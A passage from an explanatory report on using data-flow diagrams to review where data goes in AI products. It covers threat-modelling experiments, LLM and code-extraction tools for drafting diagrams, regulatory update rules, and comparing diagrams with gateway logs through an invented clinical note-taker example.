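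The two groups with the diagram accepted fewer real threats than the two without it. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so a strict reader could take the difference as evidence that the diagram did harm. Mbaka and Tuma saw no strong effect in either direction, which seems a fair conclusion for a pilot with about ten students per group.

One of their bogus threats helps explain why the diagram was of little use. In it, an outsider without an account submits harmful code to the GitHub repository. Mbaka and Tuma classify this as bogus because the repository's owner can set rules that protect its branches, but a data-flow diagram doesn't show whether the owner has set them. Each threat also came with a text that named the components it affected, so students already had some of the information they would have looked up in the diagram.

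After the pilot, Mbaka and Tuma planned to drop the group that had only a diagram and to recruit practitioners. The final experiment nevertheless had four groups, according to *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Mbaka, 2025), a set of slides from a July 2025 workshop. The slides report that some extra material was "not better than none", that more was not better than some, and that diagrams and AI advice were equivalent. They give no figures for this experiment and do not state whether the participants were practitioners or students.

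Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached much the same conclusion in a related experiment, *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, in which 98 students in two countries also judged a mixture of real and fabricated threats. The students had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between the parts of a system. Adding a data-flow diagram had no significant effect on their judgements, although they considered data-flow diagrams more useful when they also had a sequence diagram.

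A non-significant result can simply mean that an experiment was too small. Mbaka's slides make a stronger claim about this one, that performance with and without the data-flow diagram was statistically equivalent. To show equivalence, researchers choose a margin δ and then test whether the difference between the two group averages, μ₁ and μ₂, stays within it:

−δ < μ₁ − μ₂ < δ.

The strength of the claim depends on δ. With a wide margin, a difference that matters in practice could still count as equivalent.

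These results are compatible with the Hamburg experiment because the tasks differ. The Hamburg students had to find out what a system contained, and the diagram saved them from searching unfamiliar code. Mbaka's participants had to judge a claim already described to them. Asking where patient data goes is closer to the Hamburg task, while asking whether an attacker could steal it from there is closer to Mbaka's.

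### Trials of STRIDE and of other symbols

Earlier trials tested the whole STRIDE method. The best known is a 2015 study by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, which measured the productivity, precision and recall of people who used Microsoft's technique. Productivity is the number of threats found per hour. If TP is the number of real threats that participants found, FP the number of false ones and FN the number of real threats they missed, then

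precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN).

Mbaka and Tuma cite the study as finding that the diagrams are easy to learn and that the process takes a lot of time. Drawing the diagram is part of the method, so the study can describe how well people do with STRIDE but can't show how much the diagram contributes to their success.

Other researchers have compared two ways of applying the checklist. STRIDE-per-element, the version Shostack described, checks each element separately. STRIDE-per-interaction checks a flow together with its sender and receiver, much like a row in a crossing summary. For the note-taker's error reports, an analyst using the first method examines the log store and the arrow separately. With the second, the analyst examines the transcription software sending text to an outside company's log store, which draws attention to the change of zone.

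The evidence for this apparent advantage is weak. In an experiment by Mbaka and Tuma, teams that used the per-interaction method did better, but the differences in productivity and precision weren't significant. Other researchers applied both methods to a model of an electricity grid and found that the per-element method caught threats that the other missed. They did the analysis themselves, so their result may not hold for other people. An organisation can reasonably choose whichever method its staff find easier.

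The choice of symbols may matter more. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (Liebl, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) adds one symbol for links to the physical world, such as microphones and motors, and another for communication interfaces, such as Wi-Fi and USB. In its experiment, 12 students used the extended notation and 14 used ordinary data-flow diagrams to analyse a small shoulder-worn robot that works as a voice assistant and monitors its owner's health. The robot records coughs and sends health data to the cloud for analysis.

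Liebl and colleagues compared how many attack scenarios the groups identified and how long they spent. They conclude that the extended notation can reveal many additional scenarios. This supports the idea that people tend to examine what they have a symbol for, and an analyst who doesn't know how to draw a microphone may leave it out. Both groups had diagrams, so the experiment can't show whether a diagram is better than none. Counting attack scenarios also doesn't measure how many places a recording can reach.

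### How experienced reviewers read a diagram

Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024), in *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, interviewed 12 medical device security professionals, nine of whom had more than ten years of experience. Each received a context diagram and a data-flow diagram for two of three invented devices: an insulin pump with a glucose monitor, a surgical robot and a DNA sequencer. The researchers drew the diagrams in the style of the MITRE and MDIC playbook and told participants that the diagrams weren't exhaustive. They asked participants to think aloud for up to 30 minutes about each device.

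Most methods advise an analyst to go through a diagram in order. Few of the experts did so in the 24 reviews.

| Way of moving through the diagram | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Component by component, in order | 6 |
| Pair by pair of connected components, in order | 1 |
| Along one use, such as an operation or a software update | 6 |
| No fixed order, or a mixture | 11 |

Half of the experts changed their approach between the two devices. All said they worked in this flexible way in their jobs too. One complained that formal methods kept them from following up promising ideas, which gave the paper its title. Some experts started with a threat, while others saw a component and immediately named a safeguard for it.

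The experts drew on their experience to fill in things the diagrams left out. One, who didn't know surgical robots, suspected that the robot's cart had open network ports, because manufacturers often leave some open to deliver updates. Five raised the problem of old devices that hospitals can't afford to replace, which none of the scenarios mentioned.

The FDA recommends a separate view for attacks that could harm several patients, but only two of the 12 experts mentioned such attacks. None checked their finished analysis for gaps. All 12 discussed the integrity and availability of data, while nine discussed confidentiality. One explained that servers used only for data analysis would get lower priority, because an attack on them might affect patient data but wouldn't endanger the patient during surgery.

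That order of priorities makes sense for a surgical robot, but it suggests that a safety-minded reviewer may not follow patient data everywhere it can go. The exposure search is mechanical and easy to leave unfinished, so it seems better to have software do it, or to make one person responsible for every row of the crossing summary. The experts can then spend their time on questions that need experience.

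Thompson and colleagues didn't measure how good the experts' analyses were, and no group worked without diagrams, so the study can't show whether diagrams improve the analyses. The sample of twelve people is small, though so is the field. The study is still good evidence about how specialists use diagrams.

### Language models as readers of diagrams

Software can also act as the reviewer. In *ThreMoLIA*, Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) propose a tool that uses a language model to find threats in applications that themselves contain language models. A data-flow diagram describes the application. The tool retrieves threat lists and earlier analyses for the model and checks the quality of the result. In a modest first trial, they described a simple application to GPT-3.5 and requested an analysis, and the model responded with a question about which method to use.

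Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, ran the tool with GPT-5 on two applications deliberately built with security flaws. AzureGoat is a cloud system with 7 known flaws. VulnBank is a bank's website with 63, including 10 in an AI customer-support assistant. The researchers compared the tool with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from a diagram using a fixed library of rules.

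The measure was coverage, the share of known flaws that at least one of the listed threats described:

coverage = flaws covered / flaws known.

| Application | Tool | Flaws covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| AzureGoat | Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 | 57.1% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, diagram only | 46 of 63 | 73.0% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, with some documentation | 54 of 63 | 85.7% |
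| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, with more documentation | 52 of 63 | 82.5% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, last two results merged | 58 of 63 | 92.1% |
| VulnBank | Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 | 55.6% |

Microsoft's tool missed all 10 flaws in the AI assistant, and the best versions of ThreMoLIA found all 10. Without those flaws, Microsoft's tool would still trail on VulnBank, with 35 of 53 flaws found against 48 for the merged result. The result for the diagram alone is the most relevant to reviewers, since it shows that a drawing can carry enough information for a language model to predict almost three-quarters of the flaws. Adding documentation didn't always help, as the version with the most documentation found two fewer flaws than the version with less.

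Coverage ignores false alarms, so a tool that listed every conceivable threat would score 100% and be useless. Adamov and colleagues rightly argue that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw, but a reviewer still has to read each one. They also developed ThreMoLIA themselves, and an expert judged whether each threat matched a flaw, so the matching may have been generous. The merged result combines two runs, whereas Microsoft's tool had one. GPT-5's training data may have included the two applications. Adamov and colleagues renamed them to make them harder to recognise, but the model might still recognise the design.

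The experiment compared tools, so it doesn't show what a person would do with either list. The students in Mbaka and Tuma's pilot accepted many bogus threats on a model's advice. Somebody would still need to check a longer list from a better model.

### Students as stand-ins for reviewers

Most participants in these experiments were students, because they are available in larger numbers than professionals. Schneider and colleagues also argue that students suited their question, which was whether diagrams help people with little security experience. Their students had 1.1 years of work experience on average and little practice in reading Java.

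The defence is reasonable for that question, but it limits what we can conclude about experts. The Hamburg students gained most where they would otherwise have needed to know the Java technologies. An experienced Java developer already has that knowledge and would probably gain less. The students also volunteered, so they may have been more motivated than a normal class.

For judging threats, the bias could go the other way. Half of the 41 students in Mbaka and Tuma's pilot were new to secure design. Specialists might benefit more from the diagram because they know which arrows to worry about, like the expert who suspected open ports. Mbaka's slides list the use of students as a limitation of most of the research.

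The people who review AI products are often neither computing students nor security specialists. In the note-taker example, the reviewer might be a practice manager or an information-governance officer who has never read source code. Such a reviewer can't search the code, so a diagram may be the only technical description they can use. They may also find it harder to read than the Hamburg students did, who had attended a lecture on the notation. None of these experiments included reviewers of this kind.

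### The missing trial

None of the studies above tested in a controlled trial whether diagrams help people review an AI system or find out where data can go. The third Hamburg task comes closest to testing the second question, but it covers only one step from one service. Liebl and colleagues used a device with a voice assistant, but gave every participant a diagram. VulnBank contains an AI assistant, but only software reviewed it.

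The experiments also did not test diagrams with missing arrows, the most important problem in the earlier cases. The Hamburg diagrams came from the code and served as part of the answer key. A reviewer who trusts an incomplete diagram might do worse than one who has no diagram and has to look for the connections.

The note-taker could serve as the basis for such a trial. Every reviewer would receive the supplier's description and its configuration files, and a random process would assign each one to one of three groups:

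- no diagram;
- the complete physical diagram;
- the same diagram without the flow of error reports to the monitoring vendor.

Each reviewer would list the zones that each of the five classes of data can reach. The correct answer has four zones for each class, or 20 entries in total. A reviewer who relied entirely on the incomplete diagram would omit the monitoring vendor from all five lists and score 15. The supplier's materials should also mention a fifth company that receives no patient data, so that reviewers who list everything lose points. If the third group found the vendor less often than the first, the incomplete diagram would have done harm.

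A trial like this needs more people than most of the experiments above had. Under the usual assumptions, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of reviewers per group is roughly

n = 2 × (2.8 / d)²,

where d is the difference between two group averages, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation, n is about 63, or 189 reviewers for the three groups. A difference of a full standard deviation would need only 16 per group, or 48 in all.

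## Keeping the diagrams current

An accurate diagram can become incomplete as soon as an engineer connects a new supplier. Several sets of rules therefore require organisations to update their diagrams or the documents that contain them. The rules differ on which changes call for an update and how long organisations have to make it.

### What the rules require

The payment-card industry has the most explicit rule. Companies that store, process or transmit card data must follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). The standard covers an AI system if, for example, customers type card numbers into a support chatbot. Requirement 1.2.4 calls for an accurate data-flow diagram that shows every flow of account data (card numbers and related details) across systems and networks. Companies must update the diagram "as needed upon changes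 to the environment", which includes small changes, but the rule sets no deadline. Requirement 12.5.2, as quoted by the Cloud Security Alliance, also requires companies to confirm which systems fall under the standard at least every 12 months and after any significant change, and to update all their data-flow diagrams as part of that check.

The council also tells assessors how to test each requirement, and its test for data-flow diagrams is weaker than its test for network diagrams. Assessors compare a network diagram with the network's configuration, but they check a data-flow diagram by reading it and related documents and interviewing staff. People who forgot a flow when drawing the diagram may well forget it in the interview too. Requirement 1.4.4 is a better model for claims about AI systems. For that requirement, the assessor checks that the diagrams show no direct route from an untrusted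 network to stored card data, then examines the settings that should prevent one.

The UK Health Security Agency's *Threat modelling* requires teams to analyse the threats to every system, whatever its size, when it is new, when it changes significantly, when it connects to a new external partner or service, after a security incident, and at least once a year. Teams must update the analysis, which includes a data-flow diagram, within 30 days of a significant change or new threat intelligence. The agency grades teams green for updating within 30 days, amber for within 60, and red if the analysis is out of date or nobody maintains it.

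A 30-day limit works well only if changes are rare. If significant changes come every T days and the team takes L days to update the diagram, the diagram is out of date for a share of the time equal to

L / T, when L is less than T.

If a system changes every 90 days and the team updates the diagram 30 days after each change, the diagram is wrong a third of the time. If the system changes every 30 days, the diagram is always one version behind, even though the team still meets its update target.

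The companion page, UKHSA's *Threat modelling deliverables*, requires the diagram to show key components and data stores, external entities, trust boundaries and the classification of the data. It recommends a high-level drawing without implementation detail. The agency expects more from outsiders who apply for its protected data, as described in the note-taker case. The note-taker's error reports (F7) exist because of a logging setting, so a team that followed the internal advice might reasonably leave them out of its diagram.

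The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest duty to update but is the vaguest about when an update is due. According to the European Commission's *Article 11*, an online copy of the current text, the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, must draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it "up-to date". The Act lists no events that require an update and sets no deadline.

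The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents of that documentation. Providers must describe the architecture, including how the software components feed into one another, and how the system interacts with outside software and other AI systems. They must also describe any pre-trained systems or tools from third parties, and relevant changes over the system's lifetime. The annex doesn't mention data-flow diagrams, trust boundaries or retention periods for user data, but a physical diagram with a crossing summary would be an efficient way to supply most of the required information.

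*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those that belong to products already under EU safety law. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A provider that relies on this exception would benefit from keeping dated diagrams from before the deadline, because they are the obvious evidence that the design hasn't changed significantly. The regulation also lets small and medium-sized firms, and slightly larger ones, supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form.

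| | PCI DSS | UKHSA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-flow diagram required? | Yes, or another technical solution that shows the flows | Yes | No, but a description of the architecture |
| What triggers an update | Changes to the environment | Significant change or new threat intelligence; a new partner or an incident calls for a new analysis | No list of events |
| Deadline | None | 30 days | None |
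| Regular check | Every 12 months | Every 12 months | None in Article 11 |
| Who checks | Assessor | A colleague and a Security Architect | Authorities and notified bodies, which assess products before sale |

If the note-taker's supplier starts using a second language model provider when the first is busy, UKHSA's rule requires the team to analyse the threats again, because the provider is a new external service. If the product were high-risk under the AI Act, its description of third-party systems would be out of date at once, but the Act sets no deadline for correcting it. When an engineer only switches on more detailed logging, UKHSA's rule applies if somebody judges the change significant, which is unlikely for a logging setting. UK Government Security, which publishes security guidance for government services, advises teams to analyse the threats that a change introduces, whatever its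 size. That is the better rule for data exposure, because a single setting can add a zone.

### Changes in an AI system that should trigger an update

The word "significant" is hard to apply to AI systems because some important changes leave every arrow in the diagram unchanged. The table lists seven changes and what each one alters.

| Change | Context diagram | Logical diagram | Physical diagram | Crossing summary |
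|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version of the same model | None | None | Version label | Evidence: version and date |
| New model provider | New rectangle, if providers are outside the circle | Trust boundary around the model's step | New box, zone and connection | Rows for the request and the reply |
| New retrieval source | New rectangle, if an outsider runs it | New store, with an arrow to the step that assembles the prompt | Owner and location of the store | New row, with the authors of the content |
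| New tool | New rectangle, if an outsider runs it | New process, with arrows for request and response | Server and credential | New rows, with scope and expiry |
| Longer log retention | None | None | None | Retention |
| New region | None | None | Country label | Evidence: contract terms for the transfer |
| Training on user data | None | New training process, with arrows from the stored data to the weights | Training servers and copies of the data | Retention, and a new row if another party does the training |

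The context diagram is the least sensitive of the three to these changes. It stays the same for at least four of the seven, and for all seven if the analyst has drawn every supplier inside the circle. A buyer who asks for a new context diagram each year may therefore receive an identical one after a major change.

Longer log retention alters no diagram at all, although it can change the risk a great deal. If the note-taker's error-monitoring vendor keeps log entries for 60 working days instead of 20, it holds

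30 × 1 × 60 = 1,800 excerpts

at a time instead of 600. Only the retention column shows the difference. Training on user data is easy to miss for another reason. The company that trains the model may already have the data, so there may be no new crossing.

A provider can plan for some of these changes in advance, and Annex IV requires a description of them. The FDA accepts similar change plans for medical devices. The crossing summary still needs the date each planned change took effect, so that a reviewer investigating a bad answer can tell which model version produced it.

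### Extracting diagrams from source code

One way to keep up is to have a program redraw the diagram whenever the code changes. Schneider and Scandariato (2023), in *Automatic Extraction of Security-Rich Dataflow Diagrams for Microservice Applications written in Java*, present such a program, Code2DFD. The diagrams in the Hamburg experiment have the same format as its output. It reads code as text and doesn't run the application. The work goes in stages:

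1. Code2DFD parses the build and configuration files, which list the application's services, their names and ports, and some of the connections between them.
2. It searches for keywords with a fixed meaning. For example, one line in a Java program can start a server that decides who may log in, so finding that line is enough evidence to add the server to the diagram.
3. It follows names that the developers made up. If the code creates a password encoder from a known library and calls it "encoder", the program then searches for "encoder" and finds the line that encodes the password. The search can continue into other files.
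4. It runs 43 small extractors in sequence, each for one technology. Each extractor receives the diagram so far and adds what it finds, including clues that a later extractor may need.
5. It saves the result as a picture and a structured text file, with the file and line number that prove each item.

Schneider and Scandariato needed correct diagrams to test the program against, but found no public ones. Schneider therefore read the code of 17 open-source applications and drew their diagrams by hand. The diagrams contained 1,989 items, and three other researchers checked a sample of 200. Schneider and Scandariato used seven of the applications to develop Code2DFD and held back the other ten until the program was complete. The results below are for those ten.

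| Item | Correct | Wrongly added | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services, including databases | 70 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| External entities | 18 | 2 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Data flows | 152 | 7 | 29 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| All annotations | 596 | 53 | 120 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Everything | 836 | 63 | 151 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

For security annotations, such as encryption or login checks, precision was 0.88 and recall was 0.75. Across the 17 applications, the program took an average of four seconds per application and a maximum of 22.

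These are good results for a prototype, but the missed data flows matter because a single missing arrow can refute a claim that data never reaches some zone. Code2DFD missed 29 of 181 flows, or about one in six. In its worst case it missed 11 of 29. Some errors were reversed arrows, each of which the researchers counted as one wrong flow and one missed flow. These errors matter in a data-exposure search because the search follows the arrows' direction. The program also drew some arrows from a service to itself.

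The test applications were small. The largest unseen one had 4,245 lines of code, and Schneider and Scandariato excluded any that were too large to diagram by hand, including one with over 300,000 lines. They don't expect size to affect accuracy, but nobody has tested this with Code2DFD. All the applications were written in Java with one framework, Spring. Many AI applications are in Python, so using Code2DFD on them would require new extractors and changes to some of the search methods.

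Other limits would remain in any language, because they concern things that source code doesn't contain:

- Code2DFD recognises the names of known libraries, so it would pass over the ordinary sentences of a prompt. A new instruction such as "include the patient's address in every search" changes what an arrow carries without changing any keyword. Many companies also store their prompts in a database.
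- No code shows what a supplier does with the data after it arrives. Whether the supplier deletes the text or trains on it depends on the supplier's own systems and on the contract.
- Engineers set many retention periods, regions and logging levels on a cloud provider's web page, called a console. These settings leave no trace in the code unless the team manages them through configuration files.

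For the note-taker, Code2DFD could probably find F7 if it had an extractor for the monitoring vendor's library, since it has an annotation for logging servers. It could find the instruction to attach transcript excerpts only if that setting were in a file. It could not find the vendor's 20-day retention period, which is set at D.

### Diagrams as text files

The structured file that Code2DFD produces is an example of a wider practice, keeping the diagram as text and letting software draw the picture. In one common format, PlantUML, each arrow is a line. F7 might read:

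`transcription --> vendor_log_store : log entries with transcript excerpts`

Programmers keep their code in version-control systems, which record who changed each line, when, and who approved it. A diagram stored as text beside the code gets the same history without extra work. A reviewer can list every line that changed since the last review, but would have to compare two versions of a picture by eye.

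UKHSA requires teams to store threat models in version control alongside the code, but to draw the data-flow diagrams in a separate tool and put them on an internal wiki. The diagram's history is therefore kept apart from the analysis based on it, so one can be updated without the other. Teams could avoid this by keeping the diagram's source file with the code and displaying a copy on the wiki.

Text files also allow an automatic check. Each time a developer proposes a change, the build system could run an extractor and compare its result with the approved diagram. If the change adds an arrow across a trust boundary, the system would hold it back until a named person approves or rejects the new crossing. Schneider and Scandariato propose using Code2DFD this way, and it is fast enough. At the accuracy they measured, the check would raise few false alarms but would miss some new flows. It would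 also miss changes made outside the code, such as when an engineer edits a console setting. Teams can narrow this gap by writing their cloud settings in files too and forbidding manual changes.

### Language models that draft and update diagrams

Code2DFD needs a new extractor for each technology, whereas a language model can read code in many languages without one. *Code2UML* (Văduva, Andreescu et al., 2026) describes five agents that draft diagrams as PlantUML text. The first plans the work, the second analyses the code, the third writes the diagram, the fourth corrects errors, and the fifth examines dependencies. A large codebase doesn't fit into a model's input, so an ordinary program first ranks the parts of the code by importance and passes on only the top ones.

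Văduva and colleagues tested this on 12 open-source projects in four programming languages, with seven types of diagram for each. The diagrams used UML, a standard set of notations for software design that doesn't include data-flow diagrams. Of the 84 results, 91.5% were valid PlantUML. The average precision for relationships between components was 0.858, so about one in seven drawn relationships was wrong. The average recall for components was 0.313, so more than two-thirds of the components in the code didn't appear.

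Văduva and colleagues attribute the low recall to deliberately favoring important parts over complete coverage. That choice makes the figure a poor comparison with Code2DFD's, which counts far fewer kinds of item. It is sensible for a developer who wants an overview of a large program, but wrong for tracing data. A method that ranks by importance could easily drop a call that sends error reports to an outside vendor, because the call plays no part in the program's main work.

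Published scores also need careful reading. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* (2026), a review of research on such tools, lists valid syntax among the most common measures of success. Valid syntax means only that the drawing software can read the file, so a diagram with a missing supplier still passes. The review notes that precision and recall require a reference diagram with the same level of detail and clear rules for what counts as a match. Adamov and colleagues describe a similar dependence on a reference in threat modelling, where tests have typically compared a tool's output with an expert's model. In such tests, a tool loses points if it finds a flow that the expert overlooked.

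Companies now offer products for this updating as well. Help Net Security's *ThreatModeler NexusAI tracks architectural changes and proposes security updates* reports the launch of a product that detects changes in an application's architecture and proposes changes to its threat model for a person to review. The report repeats the company's description and includes no test results. Văduva and colleagues tested their own system, so neither example provides independent evidence of accuracy.

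In TechTarget's *How to operationalize threat modeling with AI*, Gartner analyst William Dupre writes that AI can link code to the components that run it, draw the flows between them, and reconstruct missing parts of the documentation. He adds that the process is incomplete without human oversight. For assurance, the reconstruction is the riskiest part. A model that fills a gap with the most likely component will often be right, but its guess looks the same as a fact on the finished diagram. A team can guard against this by rejecting any drafted arrow that has no traceability link. These links also helped the Hamburg students who used them to support their answers. Arrows that a model inferred could stay in the diagram with a label such as "unconfirmed" until an engineer has checked them.

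### Comparing drawn and observed flows

The best test of whether a diagram is still accurate is probably to compare it with a record of the system's traffic, which shows what the system did rather than what its code allows.

A year after launch, the invented note-taker's physical diagram has six crossings. All the supplier's outside traffic passes through a gateway, a server that logs each connection and records the two directions separately. An analyst examines 20 working days of logs and finds seven flows.

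| Flow | Drawn? | In the logs? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: audio, tablet to supplier | Yes | Yes | Match |
| F3: transcript, supplier to model provider | Yes | Yes | Match |
| F4: draft note, model provider to supplier | Yes | Yes | Match |
| F5: draft note, supplier to tablet | Yes | Yes | Match |
| F7: log entries, supplier to monitoring vendor | Yes | Yes | Match |
| F8: record extract, practice to supplier | Yes | No | Unused |
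| F9: transcript, supplier to a second model provider | No | Yes | Undrawn |
| F10: draft note, second model provider to supplier | No | Yes | Undrawn |

Let D be the set of drawn crossings and O the set of observed ones. D has 6 members, O has 7, and 5 are in both. Then

undrawn flows = 7 − 5 = 2,

unused flows = 6 − 5 = 1,

coverage = 5 / 7 ≈ 71%.

The diagram covers 71% of the observed flows. The logs confirm 5 of the 6 drawn crossings, or 83%.

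The percentage is useful for following one system over time, but it doesn't measure how serious the gaps are. Both undrawn flows exist because an engineer set up a second model provider for busy periods. That company, a fifth trust zone, now receives full transcripts. The score would still be 71% if the two flows had only been time checks against a public server.

The unused flow needs investigation before anyone erases it. A drawn flow may be absent from the logs because it has stopped, is rare, or bypasses the gateway. Here the practice has switched off the record extract. If the supplier's permission to read the record is still valid, this is the kind of standing access that Drift's customers had, so the practice should revoke the permission before the analyst deletes the arrow. Anything from an approved note could leave the practice only through F8, so without F8 the note reaches only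 zone A.

The length of the log matters too. Suppose the second provider handles 1% of consultations. The practice has 30 consultations a day, so the chance that one day's log contains the new flow is

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%.

Over 20 working days there are 600 consultations, and the chance rises to

1 − 0.99^600 ≈ 99.8%.

This assumes the consultations are independent. In practice, overloads cluster, so the true chances are somewhat lower. Flows that happen once a year, such as the export of all records when a customer leaves, need a deliberate test.

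Gateway logs miss traffic that avoids the gateway, flows within the supplier's zone such as F2, and whatever the model provider and the monitoring vendor do with the data later. If the connections are encrypted, the logs usually contain only addresses, times and sizes. A match on F3 then confirms that data went to the model provider, but not that it was only the transcript. An agent's log of its tool calls can include the content, so it would fill part of this gap.

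Software can do part of the comparison. *CATMA* (2024) presents a tool that builds one model of an application from its code and another from its behaviour while running, then shows the differences with possible explanations. In a preliminary trial on an open-source application, the tool found a wrong setting that kept a monitoring dashboard from showing data as the developers intended, and they accepted the correction. One small fault is modest evidence, but it shows that code and behaviour can differ even when nobody has changed the code. A team would still need to compare both models with the approved diagram.

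### Owners, dates and the cost of upkeep

Somebody has to resolve the differences found in such a comparison. UKHSA requires a colleague in the delivery team to review each threat model and a Security Architect to approve it. This is reasonable inside one organisation, but an AI product usually involves several. For the note-taker, the supplier should own the physical diagram, because only its engineers can see the code and the console. The practice should own the context diagram and its copy of the crossing summary, because it has to explain the data use to patients. Each row of the summary also needs a named person, most naturally from the sender's side, which decides what to send.

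The model provider is harder to involve. For high-risk systems, the 2026 European Union regulation requires the system's provider and any company that supplies it with a model, tool or service to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give. This duty takes effect on the same dates as the documentation rules. Companies that publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. A buyer could use such an agreement to require notice of new subprocessors, regions and model versions, which are the changes a customer is least able to detect.

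For PCI DSS, the PCI Security Standards Council recommends putting the date of the last update on the diagram, with the names of the people who made and approved it. Annex IV requires dates and signatures on test reports but not on the description of the architecture. A diagram last edited a year ago may still be accurate or may have been neglected, so it should also show when it was last compared with logs or settings. It should state which version of the system it describes.

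Keeping the diagrams current takes time that developers would rather spend on other work. Schneider and Scandariato cite earlier studies in which developers disliked drawing the diagrams and struggled to choose the right level of detail. Văduva and colleagues cite reports that the diagrams go out of date within weeks in projects under active development.

GDS's *Threat modelling*, guidance from the UK's Government Digital Service, gives some idea of the cost. It recommends that a team review its threat model every two months, and estimates that 90 minutes is usually enough. For a team of four, that makes

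6 × 1.5 × 4 = 36 person-hours a year.

The figure excludes the full modelling sessions that GDS suggests holding every year, or when the team plans significant changes to the architecture. The routine is a small burden for a supplier with hundreds of customers, but a heavy one for a doctors' practice that uses ten such products, which would need 360 hours for it. The practice could instead ask each supplier for the rows of its crossing summary that have changed since the last review. If the supplier keeps the summary as a text file, producing that list takes a few minutes.
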